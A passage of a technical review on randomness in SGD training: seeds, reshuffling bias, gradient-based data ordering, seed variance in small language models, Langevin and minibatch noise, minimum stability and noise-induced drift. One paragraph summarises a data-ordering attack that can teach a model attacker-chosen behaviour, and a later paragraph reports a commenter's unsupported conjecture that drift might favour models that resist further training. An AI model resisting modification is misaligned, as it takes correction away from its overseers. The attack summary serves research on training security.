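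In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) examined 85 publications in language processing and found risky uses of seeds in more than half, such as fixing a single seed for replicability or varying only the seed to produce a range of scores for comparing models. He argues that researchers should tune the seed like any other setting, such as the learning rate. Picard wants researchers to report the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum over several seeds.

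The disagreement is partly about how the score will be used. Someone who needs one good model can reasonably train several and keep the best, just as an evolutionary search keeps its best offspring. But a claim that one training method beats another is about how the methods perform with seeds that weren't chosen for their results, and the best score overstates that performance.

### Reshuffling and its bias

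The seed determines the order of the training data, among other things. The simplest scheme to analyse is sampling with replacement, in which every step draws from the whole data set, so some examples come up several times before others come up once. Most training programs instead use random reshuffling, which means they shuffle the data, go through all of it once (an epoch), then shuffle again.

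Reshuffling usually makes faster progress than sampling with replacement because it uses every example exactly once per epoch, so many of the sampling errors cancel. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) gives the error after T steps on n examples as proportional to 1/T with replacement and n/T² with reshuffling. Ignoring constants, reshuffling has the smaller error once T exceeds n, which is after the first epoch.

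But it also introduces a small bias. Take one parameter x and two minibatches with losses

L₁ = (3/2)(x − 1)² and L₂ = ½(x + 3)².

Their average is lowest at x = 0, where the two gradients are −3 and +3. Two steps of SGD from there, with a learning rate of 0.1, can end in four places.

| Minibatches used | x after two steps | Possible with reshuffling |
|---|---|---|
| L₁, then L₂ | −0.03 | yes |
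| L₂, then L₁ | 0.09 | yes |
| L₁ twice | 0.51 | no |
| L₂ twice | −0.57 | no |

When sampling with replacement, all four sequences are equally likely and the average position is 0, while with reshuffling only the first two can occur and the average is 0.03. The shuffle does not depend on the objective, yet it moves the average position away from the minimum. Reshuffling is still the better scheme here, because it raises the average loss by 0.0045, compared with 0.1485 for sampling with replacement, which scatters the positions much more.

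Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out the general form of this bias. Each minibatch computes its gradient at a point that the earlier minibatches have already shifted, which adds a small correction for every pair of minibatches. Averaged over all orders, each pair occurs equally often both ways round. But no minibatch ever follows itself within an epoch, and the absence of those pairs leaves a systematic movement. For small learning rates, the average run behaves over one epoch like very fine-grained gradient descent on a modified loss,

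L(θ) + (η/4m) Σₖ |∇Lₖ(θ)|²,

where η is the learning rate, m the number of minibatches and Lₖ the loss on minibatch k. The extra term pushes the parameters toward places where the gradients of the individual minibatches are small. In the example above, it predicts the shift of 0.03 exactly.

One part of the extra term is the squared gradient of the full loss, which also appears in gradient descent without minibatches. The rest measures how much the minibatch gradients differ from one another. If a model is large enough to fit every training example perfectly, all these gradients can be zero at once, and then the extra term doesn't move the lowest points of the loss.

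Smith and colleagues tested whether this push improves accuracy on new data by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 at a very low learning rate, where the effect should almost vanish, and adding the extra term to the loss by hand. Test accuracy rose, and the added term worked best at a strength of 1/64, the same value as the best learning rate without it, as the theory suggests. These experiments varied the learning rate and the added term rather than the sampling scheme, so they don't show that reshuffling beats sampling with replacement on new data. The derivation also assumes that the learning rate times the number of minibatches is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation.

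Later work refined the account. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) finds a related penalty on the variation among gradients. This penalty also appears when the program shuffles the data only once and reuses the order. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) interprets the effect as a pressure for gradients early and late in an epoch to point the same way. The bias still complicates theoretical analysis, and *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (2026) adds carefully scaled Gaussian noise to make reshuffled training easier to analyse.

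### Orders chosen from gradients

A random order is rarely the best one. Suppose 100 examples each have the loss ½(x − a)², where a is +1 for half of them and −1 for the other half. SGD starts at the minimum, x = 0, with a learning rate of 0.01 and one example per step. After 100 steps, sampling with replacement typically leaves x about 0.066 from the minimum, and reshuffling about 0.018. Alternating −1 and +1 examples, ending with +1, leaves it 0.003 away. Showing all the −1 examples first and then all the +1 examples leaves it 0.156 away, the largest distance any order of these examples can produce.

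*GraB* (Lu, Guo and De Sa, 2022) uses past gradients to search for good data orders automatically. It tries to keep the running sum of gradient errors small throughout an epoch, where an example's error is the difference between its gradient and the average gradient. If the errors in the first half of the epoch all point in a similar direction, the parameters drift before the second half can correct them.

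During training, GraB subtracts the previous epoch's average gradient from each example's gradient, then either adds the result to a running total or subtracts it, whichever leaves the total smaller. In the next epoch, the examples whose results were added come first, in their old order, and those whose results were subtracted come last, in reverse. Repeating this tends to improve the order from one epoch to the next. GraB needs to store only a few vectors the size of the model, while an earlier greedy method stored a gradient for every example.

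For a broad class of losses, Lu and colleagues prove an error bound for GraB proportional to T^(−2/3), compared with n^(1/3)T^(−2/3) for reshuffling, where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, the extra factor of n^(1/3) is about 37, though this compares guarantees rather than measured speeds. They tested GraB on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, text prediction and fine-tuning a small language model. It generally lowered both training and validation loss faster than reshuffling, even with settings chosen for reshuffling.

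The advantage depends on the particular loss. Lu and colleagues took the final order from a GraB run and used it throughout a new run. This fixed order did about as well as GraB on the digit task, whose loss has a single minimum, but not on CIFAR-10, whose loss has many. They explain that a good order depends on which minimum the run is approaching. GraB's order is not blind given the parameters alone, because a different loss would have produced different past gradients and so a different order.

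Using gradients to choose the order doesn't guarantee an improvement. Lu and colleagues show that the greedy method can let the running error grow in proportion to n, where a random order would keep it near √n. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) that an attacker who reorders the data, without changing any examples, can slow training, stop a model from learning or teach it behaviour of the attacker's choosing. In their experiments on images and text, one epoch in an order chosen by the attacker could undo earlier progress. Guarantees that assume a random shuffle don't cover such attacks.

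### How much seeds change language models

Nobody can afford to train a large language model 10,000 times, so the evidence comes from training fairly small ones a few times each. The most extensive comparison, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), covers ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changed both the initial parameters and the make-up of the batches. Every run trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly one pass over the data, so a single shuffle fixed the whole order.

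Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy was similar across seeds, and that the models went through the same phases of learning at about the same time. But two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in loss and ended with clearly worse scores. Models with similar scores also gave different answers. Agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions, measured with Cohen's κ, settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

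Other studies separate the effect of data order from that of the initial parameters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0072 when only the order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources contributed independently, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Either one alone seems to produce most of the variation, although five runs are too few to tell which has the larger effect. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also varied them separately, in 160-million-parameter models. The kinds of text that contributed most and least to learning changed over training in much the same way whichever one varied.

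Benchmark scores can be less stable than the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy among eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the differences remained substantial when the data order was fixed. Averaging over tasks hides much of this variation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a training run on three separate sets of data. The average over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, while scores on one set of science questions ranged from 73.8% to 75.1%. These figures exclude any differences that arise earlier in training.

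The reported spread also depends on what the seed controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which trained models on images and text, the seed changed the initial parameters but did not affect how the data was shuffled. All three runs in each group used the same data order, so the published error ranges leave out the effect of changing it. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise and data-order noise separately. It averages each run's scores over the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model) before comparing runs, so that short-term fluctuations don't count as differences between seeds.

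Whether variation of this size matters depends on the effect being studied. Two papers study pre-pretraining, in which a model is trained briefly on artificial sequences before it sees ordinary text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds. In each category of practical task, the technique either helped with all three seeds or hurt with all three, but on a grammar test its effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) ran each setup three times with 154-million-parameter models in several languages. In some setups, the technique helped in one run and hurt in another, so a single run could have led a researcher to report either result.

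## Minibatch noise in gradient descent

The shuffle determines which examples share a minibatch, and the gradient of a minibatch nearly always differs from the gradient of the full loss. These errors average to zero, but they influence which minimum the training reaches. The simplest model of their effect comes from physics, where it describes the random motion of a particle due to heat.

### Langevin dynamics

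Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with equal Gaussian noise in every direction:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ) + √(2ηT) zₖ.

Here η is the learning rate, zₖ is a fresh vector of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance one, and T is a constant called the temperature. The noise is blind because its distribution does not depend on the loss.

To see where the parameters end up, imagine a very large number of runs and let p(θ) be the density of runs at θ. The gradient carries runs downhill, which creates a flow of −p∇L. The noise spreads runs from crowded places to emptier ones, which creates a flow of −T∇p. In the long run the two flows cancel:

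p∇L + T∇p = 0.

Dividing by pT gives ∇log p = −∇L/T. So log p is −L/T plus a constant, and

p(θ) ∝ exp(−L(θ)/T).

This is the Gibbs distribution. The derivation assumes a small learning rate and a loss that rises far from the minima, which keeps runs from drifting away indefinitely.

If the gradient has an error with variance σ² in each coordinate, each step with learning rate η adds noise with variance η²σ². Setting this equal to 2ηT gives a temperature of T = ησ²/2. Averaging the gradient over B independent examples divides the error variance by B, so the temperature is proportional to η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

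### Two basins of equal depth

Suppose a loss with one parameter has two equally deep minima, with curvatures 1 and 100, separated by a high barrier. Near a minimum with curvature h, the density is a bell curve with variance T/h, and the total probability under it is proportional to √(2πT/h). The wide basin therefore holds √(100/1) = 10 times the probability of the narrow one, or about 91% against 9%.

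Runs end up in the wide basin more often because it contains more parameter values with low loss. The noise itself doesn't favour either basin, and runs in the wide one don't have a lower loss on average, since the average excess over the minimum is T/2 in both. The noise and the gradient together therefore favour volume as well as low loss.

Temperature determines how much extra depth offsets a given difference in width. The narrow basin would hold half the probability if its minimum were deeper by T × ln 10, or about 2.3T. At low temperatures, a small difference in depth outweighs a large difference in width. But the effect of width grows quickly with the number of parameters, because the ratios for separate directions multiply. A minimum that is half as sharp as another of equal depth in each of 20 directions holds (√2)²⁰, or 1,024 times, as much probability.

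Reaching this distribution can take an extremely long time. The time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by T, so raising the height from 10T to 20T makes crossings about 22,000 times rarer. A network may finish training long before it has visited both basins.

### How a minibatch produces noise

Let ∇Lᵢ be the gradient of the loss on example i. If training draws examples uniformly at random, the expected gradient of a batch is the average of all the ∇Lᵢ. This is ∇L, so the error averages zero (reshuffling adds the small bias described earlier). Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, give the covariance of the error for a batch of B examples as Σ(θ)/B, where

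Σ(θ) = averageᵢ(∇Lᵢ ∇Lᵢᵀ) − ∇L ∇Lᵀ.

Everything on the right comes from the loss. The long valley from the first section, L = ½(x² + 100y²), shows what this means if it is the average of two examples:

L₁ = ½(x + 10y)² and L₂ = ½(x − 10y)².

At (1, 0), the two gradients are (1, 10) and (1, −10), and their average is (1, 0). With one example per batch, the noise is (0, 10) or (0, −10), so all of it is in the steep direction. At (2, 0), the noise is twice as large. At the minimum, both gradients are zero, so there is no noise.

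The choice between the two examples doesn't depend on the objective, since a coin toss could make it, but the resulting perturbation does. If the losses were ½(x + y)² and ½(x − y)², the same coin toss at the same point would produce (0, 1) or (0, −1). Minibatch noise is therefore unbiased at each step, but its size and direction carry information about the objective.

### The stochastic differential equation

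To analyse many small steps together, researchers often replace SGD with a stochastic differential equation, which describes continuous movement under continuous noise:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + (ηΣ(θ)/B)^½ dW.

W is Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of adding up independent Gaussian steps. One unit of time t corresponds to 1/η steps of SGD. Each step adds noise with covariance η²Σ/B, so 1/η steps add noise with covariance ηΣ/B. If Σ were the same in every direction and at every point, the equation would describe Langevin dynamics.

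Apart from the time scale, the learning rate η and batch size B affect the equation only through their ratio η/B, so multiplying both by the same number should leave the course of training unchanged. Engineers rely on this linear scaling rule to train with large batches on many processors at once. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) uses a version of the equation in which the learning rate changes during training, so the noise depends on the current ratio of learning rate to batch size.

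*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves that the equation approximates SGD in a weak sense, meaning that averages over many runs agree even if individual runs don't. The proof applies to very small learning rates, where the noise hardly matters. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) warns against using such equations naively, since gradient descent in continuous time, which has no noise, can also qualify as a weak approximation of SGD.

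Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a way to test the equation at realistic learning rates. Simulating it directly would require the full gradient and the noise covariance at every tiny time step. Their algorithm, SVAG, divides the learning rate by a whole number l and uses two minibatches per step, with weights

(1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2.

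For l = 5, the weights are 2 and −1, so the step uses twice the first gradient minus the second. The weights add up to one, which preserves the average gradient, and their squares add up to l, which multiplies the covariance by l. Five steps at a fifth of the learning rate therefore add as much noise as one ordinary step. Setting l to 1 gives SGD. Li and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches the differential equation as l grows, so if the results barely change with l, the equation describes SGD well.

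They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 in this way with l up to 32. At a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, the accuracy curves for different l were nearly the same. When both settings were eight times as large, the curves approached one that differed from SGD's, so the equation and the scaling rule failed there.

A large learning rate causes this failure by making each step too coarse. Li and colleagues derive a test for networks with normalisation layers, whose output doesn't change when all their weights are multiplied by the same positive number. Once training has settled at a constant learning rate, the total variance of the noise should exceed the squared length of the full gradient. If it doesn't, SGD and the equation settle into measurably different states. Larger batches contain less noise, so the condition eventually fails when batch size and learning rate grow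 together. Researchers can estimate roughly the batch size at which this happens from a single small-batch run. If the noise variance in that run is eight times the squared length of the gradient, the predicted limit is about 18 times the original batch size, for the tolerance used in the experiments.

Passing the test in one setting doesn't validate the equation in general. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) reviews the equation's reported limits, including possible deviations when the learning rate is large relative to the batch size. In simulations in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022), a related equation matched SGD qualitatively, but with a noise constant fitted separately for each setting. Other optimisers need their own equations. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, by Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, derives equations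 for RMSprop and Adam, which adjust the step size for each parameter.

The direction of the noise matters too. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) stresses that on a finite data set the noise is strongly degenerate, meaning it is absent in many directions. At any point, the noise is a combination of the per-example gradients, so with 50,000 examples and 10 million parameters it covers at most 0.5% of the dimensions. Langevin noise covers all of them, so the exp(−L/T) formula doesn't apply to a real training run.

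### Are the errors Gaussian?

Another dispute is whether minibatch noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors, though rare, are far more common than in Gaussian noise. Şimşekli and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is. If so, a run could leave a basin in a single jump, the basin's width would matter more to escape than the height of its rim, and Brownian motion would be the wrong model.

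Li and colleagues prove that the measurement method behind this claim can classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise that had the same covariance as the minibatch noise at each point. It reached 89.3% test accuracy, compared with 89.4% for SGD. Matching the covariance was therefore enough to reproduce SGD's accuracy in this experiment, though this doesn't show that the real noise is Gaussian. The paper's main experiments are on images, so language models may behave differently.

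### Why the noise follows the curvature

In the two-example valley, the noise at (1, 0) lies in the steep direction. Something similar happens in many networks because the same quantities determine both noise and curvature. Suppose the loss on an example is half the squared difference between the model's output f and the correct answer. Its gradient is then the error f − y times ∇f, the sensitivity of the output to each parameter. Near a minimum with low loss, the Hessian is approximately

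G = averageᵢ(∇fᵢ ∇fᵢᵀ),

known as the Fisher matrix. Noise is large where errors and sensitivities are large, and curvature is large where sensitivities are large.

If the errors are unrelated to the sensitivities, and the full gradient is small compared with the per-example gradients, the covariance is roughly Σ ≈ 2L·G. The noise is then stronger in steep directions and shrinks with the loss. Wu and colleagues say that this approximation can't hold in general, so they measure how much of it survives with a loss-scaled alignment factor:

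μ(θ) = trace(ΣG) / (2L‖G‖²).

Here ‖G‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared curvatures in all directions. The factor is 1 if the approximation is exact and near 0 if there is almost no noise in the steep directions.

In the example, μ is 0.9999 at (1, 0) but about 0.0001 at (0, 1). At (0, 1), the two gradients are (10, 100) and (−10, 100), which have the same component in the steep direction and differ only in the flat one. Wu and colleagues therefore also use a relaxed factor that does not subtract ∇L∇Lᵀ and equals 1 at both points.

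They prove that μ is at least 1 for linear networks trained on unlimited Gaussian data. In experiments on a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, μ fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the model grew more than a hundredfold.

Wang and Wu extend the theory to finite data and to two-layer nonlinear networks, using the relaxed factor. They also compare noise with curvature in one direction v at a time, through the ratio

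vᵀΣ₁v / (2L · vᵀGv),

where Σ₁ is the covariance without the subtraction. For small networks, the ratio stayed fairly close to 1 across directions. For the larger image classifiers ResNet-38 and VGG-13, sharper directions still tended to have more noise, but the ratio varied much more. The evidence for a precise match is therefore weakest in the networks closest to practical use.

Even a rough match between noise and curvature can make the preference for flat minima much stronger than in the Langevin model. With equal noise everywhere, doubling a basin's curvature makes runs leave it only √2 times as fast. If the noise variance is proportional to curvature, doubling the curvature also doubles the basin's temperature. A barrier ten times the temperature in the flatter basin is then only five times the temperature in the sharper one, and this alone makes escape about 150 times as frequent.

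### Which minima SGD can stay in

In such calculations, the escape time still grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. Wu and colleagues argue that this can't explain how fast SGD leaves sharp minima in practice. They instead ask which minima are stable, meaning that a run starting nearby stays nearby. Their analysis covers squared-error losses and models large enough to fit every training example. At a minimum where the model fits every example, the loss and the noise are both zero, so SGD stops if it lands exactly there.

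Suppose it lands slightly to one side. Near the minimum, the Hessian H is close to G, and the noise contributes at least (η²/2B) trace(HΣ) to the expected loss after the next step. By the definition of μ, this is

(η²μ‖H‖²/B) × L.

If the factor in brackets is above 1, the expected loss grows, which makes the noise larger, which makes the loss grow further. A stable minimum must therefore satisfy

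‖H‖ ≤ (1/η)√(B/μ₀),

where μ₀ is a lower bound on the alignment factor. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch rules out more of the sharp minima.

Without noise, only the earlier limit of 2/η on each curvature applies. For example, suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the batch size is 4, the alignment factor is 1, and a minimum has 100 directions of curvature 10. Gradient descent without noise can stay at this minimum because 10 is below the limit of 20. But ‖H‖ is 100, five times the SGD limit of 20, so the expected loss rises at least 25-fold per step. If the quadratic approximation held that far, the expected loss would go from one millionth to at least 0.39 in four steps. A batch size of 100 or more would satisfy the SGD bound.

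The noise's effect depends on both its direction and how its variance changes with the loss. If the same model has a million parameters and the same total noise variance is spread equally over all of them, the noise's contribution to the growth factor drops from 25 to 0.0025, because almost all of the perturbation is in directions in which the loss barely changes. If the variance stayed bounded as the loss rose, the noise could raise the expected loss only linearly with time.

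To test the theory, Wu and colleagues let gradient descent nearly converge and then switched to minibatches at the same learning rate. The minimum was stable without noise, so any escape had to come from the noise. In small-scale experiments, the runs reached a region of high loss within about ten steps. Image classifiers with up to 110 layers also escaped exponentially fast. For some networks, the final solution's measured sharpness was close to the theoretical limit, especially with small batches.

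The bound is a necessary condition for stability, so SGD may still leave a minimum that satisfies it. The bound also doesn't determine which of the permitted minima SGD will reach.

### Where SGD goes when it escapes

Gradient descent leaves a minimum along the sharpest direction, where the curvature exceeds the limit, while movement in the stable directions dies away. Wang and Wu show that SGD also moves substantially along flatter directions. Even if the noise concentrates in steep directions, the flat ones can account for substantial movement because there are many more of them. Wang and Wu's lower bound on how the loss divides between two groups of directions during escape is proportional to the ratio of the groups' summed squared curvatures. For example, one direction of curvature 10 contributes 100 to such a sum, while 400 directions of curvature 1 contribute 400.

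They illustrate the possible benefit with the loss

L = w₂² / (2(w₁² + 1)).

Every point with w₂ = 0 is a minimum, and these points form a valley that gets flatter as w₁ moves away from zero. Wang and Wu repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, so that each run left the valley floor and settled again. SGD moved along the valley to flatter places, while gradient descent only bounced from side to side. Wang and Wu leave open how this mechanism works in practical networks.

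A flatter minimum can represent the same function as a sharper one. Li and colleagues mention an objection by Dinh and others (2017), who argued that sharp minima can generalise well too. For example, a model that computes abx, with parameters a and b and input x, computes the same function at a = b = 1 as at a = 10 and b = 0.1. But for a single example with x = 1 and a correct answer of 1, the largest curvature is 2 at the first setting and about 100 at the second. At a learning rate of 0.1, only the first is stable. Noise and step size can therefore select flat parameters without changing any prediction, which is one reason flatness alone is an uncertain guide to accuracy on new data.

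### A steeper relationship than proportionality

Much of the earlier theory assumed that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) explain in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* why this can't be a general law. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the Hessian by 10 but the covariance by 100, because the covariance contains products of two gradients. The approximation 2L·G scales the same way as the covariance because it includes the loss as a factor.

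For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting categories, the standard argument for proportionality holds only if the model's predicted probabilities match those in the data. Training labels are fixed, so the model would have to give every correct label a probability of exactly 1, which would require infinitely large weights.

Zhang and colleagues derive a different relationship between the covariance and H. Replacing one training example with a similar one of the same class has the same effect on a layer's output as a small change in that layer's weights. The resulting change in the gradient is approximately the example's Hessian times this change in weights. The covariance therefore depends on the average of the squared per-example Hessians, while H is the average of the unsquared Hessians.

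Two directions can be equally sharp in the full loss but have different amounts of minibatch noise if curvature varies across examples. If every example has curvature 1 in one direction, the average and the average square are both 1. If one example in ten has curvature 10 in another direction and the rest have none, the average is still 1 but the average square is 10, so the second direction has ten times the noise.

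Zhang and colleagues tested the relationship in fully connected layers, in which every input affects every output. Within a single layer, noise variance was proportional to curvature raised to a power γ. They prove that γ must lie between 1 and 2 wherever such a power law holds near a minimum where all the per-example curvatures are non-negative. Measured values of γ were near 1 for squared error and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy. At 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature has about 630 times the noise variance.

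The two losses gave different results because, in the cross-entropy models, examples with unusually high curvature tended to be sharp in the same directions as the full loss. When Zhang and colleagues gave every example the same leading curvature, the exponent for cross-entropy fell toward 1, while the squared-error results hardly changed. They don't know why cross-entropy produces this correlation.

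The exponent varies between layers, and combined data from several layers may not fit a single power law. The squared-error results are broadly consistent with the stability theory, which also assumes squared error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that for cross-entropy, the stronger noise in sharp directions might increase the bias toward flat minima, but they didn't test this.

### Large gradients that make no progress

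Noise also affects how to interpret the gradient. In many networks, a few directions have very high curvature and the rest are nearly flat. Late in training, most of the gradient often lies in the sharp directions, but Song and colleagues (2024) found that updates restricted to those directions often fail to reduce the loss. Updates restricted to the flat directions do reduce it, although they contain only a small part of the gradient. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains this result for quadratic losses with Gaussian noise of fixed covariance.

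The valley L = ½(x² + 100y²) shows how this happens. Suppose the gradient noise has variance 1 along x and 100 along y, and the learning rate is 0.01. At (1, 0.1), the gradient is (1, 10), so 99% of its squared length is in the steep direction. A step along y alone lowers the expected loss by 1 through the average gradient but raises it by 1 through curvature and noise, so the expected loss doesn't change. A step along x alone lowers it by 0.0099. The steep gradient is large because noise keeps moving the parameters away from the valley floor, and each step mostly undoes the effect of previous ones.

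Deng and colleagues find a range of step sizes in which the part of the update in sharp directions raises the expected loss while the part in flat directions lowers it. The range exists as long as the share of the gradient in sharp directions is below a threshold, which approaches 100% as the gap in curvature between sharp and flat directions grows. They show that, after a large initial displacement, this share first falls and later settles at a high level. In simulations with 500 parameters, that level approached 100% as the gap grew. The proofs assume fixed noise and a very large number of parameters, so they offer only a plausible explanation of what Song and colleagues saw in networks whose noise and curvature change during training.

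### The cost in training loss

In the same valley, the parameters keep jumping from wall to wall as long as the noise and learning rate stay fixed. With a learning rate of 0.01, this movement along y adds 0.5 to the loss on average. Reducing the rate to 0.001 cuts the addition to about 0.026 but makes progress along x ten times slower. Minibatch noise therefore favours flatness but raises training loss, and the learning rate and batch size control this trade-off.

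Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, measured this trade-off. They borrow the idea of free energy from physics:

F = U − TS,

where U is the average training loss and S is the entropy, a measure of how widely the parameters spread. In Langevin dynamics, exp(−L/T) is the distribution that minimises F. Sadrtdinov and colleagues asked whether SGD behaves as if it were minimising F too, with a temperature that depends on the learning rate.

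They trained a small and a large version of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps at a range of fixed learning rates. The small version couldn't fit all the training examples. Its loss and entropy settled at higher levels for higher learning rates, and the temperature inferred from them rose steadily with the learning rate. The large version behaved similarly at moderate learning rates. At low rates, its loss and entropy kept falling, and the inferred temperature decayed toward zero.

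Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradients of individual examples at the minimum. In the small model, these gradients cancel out but aren't each zero, so the noise continues. The large model can fit every example, so each gradient is zero and the noise stops.

The test of the free-energy idea is fairly lenient. The researchers compute the temperature as the change in loss divided by the change in entropy between learning rates, which largely ensures that F is lowest at the observed rate. They could have found that the temperature was undefined or fell as the learning rate rose, but they didn't. They also had to estimate the entropy roughly, from 1,000 successive states of a run.

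The rising loss doesn't depend on that interpretation. Sadrtdinov and colleagues note that many large pretrained models can't memorise their vast training sets, so the extra loss from minibatch noise persists until the learning rate falls. In a model that fits every example, the extra loss can disappear because the noise stops once the model makes no errors, though random changes to the labels would keep the noise going.

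## Label noise and drift toward low-noise regions

Langevin noise is equally strong everywhere, but the strength of minibatch noise depends on position. In the two-example valley, minibatch noise was twice as strong at (2, 0) as at (1, 0), and it vanished at the minimum. Noise that varies in this way can move parameters systematically even if it averages zero at every point, an effect physicists call noise-induced drift.

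### Why quiet places fill up

John Wentworth applied the idea to training in *SGD's Bias* (2021), an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He pictures a pollen grain in water that is warmer on one side. Water molecules kick the grain around in the warm part until it wanders out, and it takes longer to leave the cool part because it moves slowly there.

In the comments he gives a simpler model, a random walk along a row of states. The walker is equally likely to step left or right, but it leaves state k at its own rate rₖ. In the long run, crossings between neighbouring states must balance, so

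pₖrₖ = pₖ₋₁rₖ₋₁,

where pₖ is the share of time spent in state k. Suppose there are only two states, with rates 1 and 4. The walker stays for one unit of time on average in the quiet state and a quarter of a unit in the loud one. It visits them alternately, so it spends 1/1.25, or 80%, of its time in the quiet state.

The continuous version follows from the same bookkeeping. Each state loses walkers at rate rₖpₖ and gains half of what each neighbour loses, so pₖ changes by half the second difference of rp. As the steps shrink, this becomes a second derivative. Adding an average push μ gives the Fokker–Planck equation for the density p of runs at θ:

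∂p/∂t = −∂(μp)/∂θ + ∂²(Dp)/∂θ².

Here 2D(θ) is the variance that the noise adds per unit of time. By the product rule, runs flow past θ at the rate

(μ − D′)p − Dp′,

where a prime means a derivative with respect to θ. The term −Dp′ is ordinary spreading from crowded places to emptier ones. The term −D′ sits beside μ and acts like an extra push toward lower noise. If μ is zero, the flow stops once Dp is the same everywhere, so the density is inversely proportional to D, as in the walk.

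In the stochastic differential equation for SGD, the noise adds variance ηΣ/B per unit of time. So D = ηΣ/2B, and with many parameters the drift is

−(η/2B) ∇·Σ,

where ∇· is the divergence, the counterpart of D′ in many dimensions. Wentworth has the same coefficient, although one reader quotes his formula without the factor of ½. His intermediate lines make both the mean and the variance of a step too small by a factor of the batch size, but he shortens the unit of time by the same factor, so the errors cancel. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128, η/2B is about 0.0004. The drift therefore matters mainly where the gradient is close to zero.

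"Drift" is a slightly misleading word because, away from any boundary, the average position doesn't move. Suppose a parameter starts at 1 and a coin toss multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.5 at each step. Its average stays at 1, but after 100 steps with 50 heads and 50 tails, the parameter itself is below one millionth. Nearly all runs collect near zero, where the noise is weak, and a few enormous values keep the average at 1. Wentworth concedes something similar in the comments, suggesting that the system is more likely than not to drift one way, rather than drifting that way on average.

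### Reading the noise at the start or the end of a step

Steven Byrnes objected in a comment on the post that varying diffusion doesn't always concentrate particles. In a room at constant temperature, air is equally dense inside and outside a pile of rocks, even though its molecules move slowly through the gaps between the rocks. He wondered, "very speculatively", whether it matters if one evaluates the noise at the start or end of a step.

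If the length of a step depends on D at the point where the step ends, steps into regions of higher D are slightly longer than steps into regions of lower D. To leading order, this adds an average push of +D′, which exactly cancels the −D′ in the flow. Only the spreading term −Dp′ remains, so the runs end up evenly distributed. The same thing can happen in the walk. A narrow gap between rocks slows the walker equally in both directions, and if the two crossing rates are equal, the walker spends half its time on each side.

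SGD computes the gradient at the current parameters before moving, so the noise in each step depends on where the step starts, and the drift term remains. Wentworth reached the same conclusion in a reply by considering the random walk.

This shows the direction of the drift but not what kind of model it favours. Wentworth suspected that it favours models whose modular structure mirrors that of their environment, but said he had little theory or evidence for this. *SGD Understood through Probability Current*, another forum post, derives a similar preference for low variance. Its simulations matched the equations in simple cases but became unstable on the loss that the post was meant to explain. One commenter on Wentworth's post conjectured, without evidence, that the drift could favour models that make their gradients nearly uniform across examples, which might let them resist further training.

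### Random labels as a test case

Minibatch noise is hard to use for testing these ideas because it fades as the model fits its data. Researchers can maintain noise by adding new random errors to the training labels at every step. These errors are blind, since a coin toss can generate them, and the experimenter knows their exact size.

They also produce a kind of drift that does move the average. Take the loss from the previous section,

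L = w₂² / (2(w₁² + 1)),

whose valley floor at w₂ = 0 gets flatter as w₁ moves away from zero. At w₁ = 1, a displacement of w₂ = +0.1 produces a gradient of −0.0025 along w₁, and so does a displacement of −0.1. Jitter across the valley averages zero, but its effect along the valley depends on its square, which doesn't. Every displacement, to either side, makes gradient descent push w₁ outward to flatter ground.

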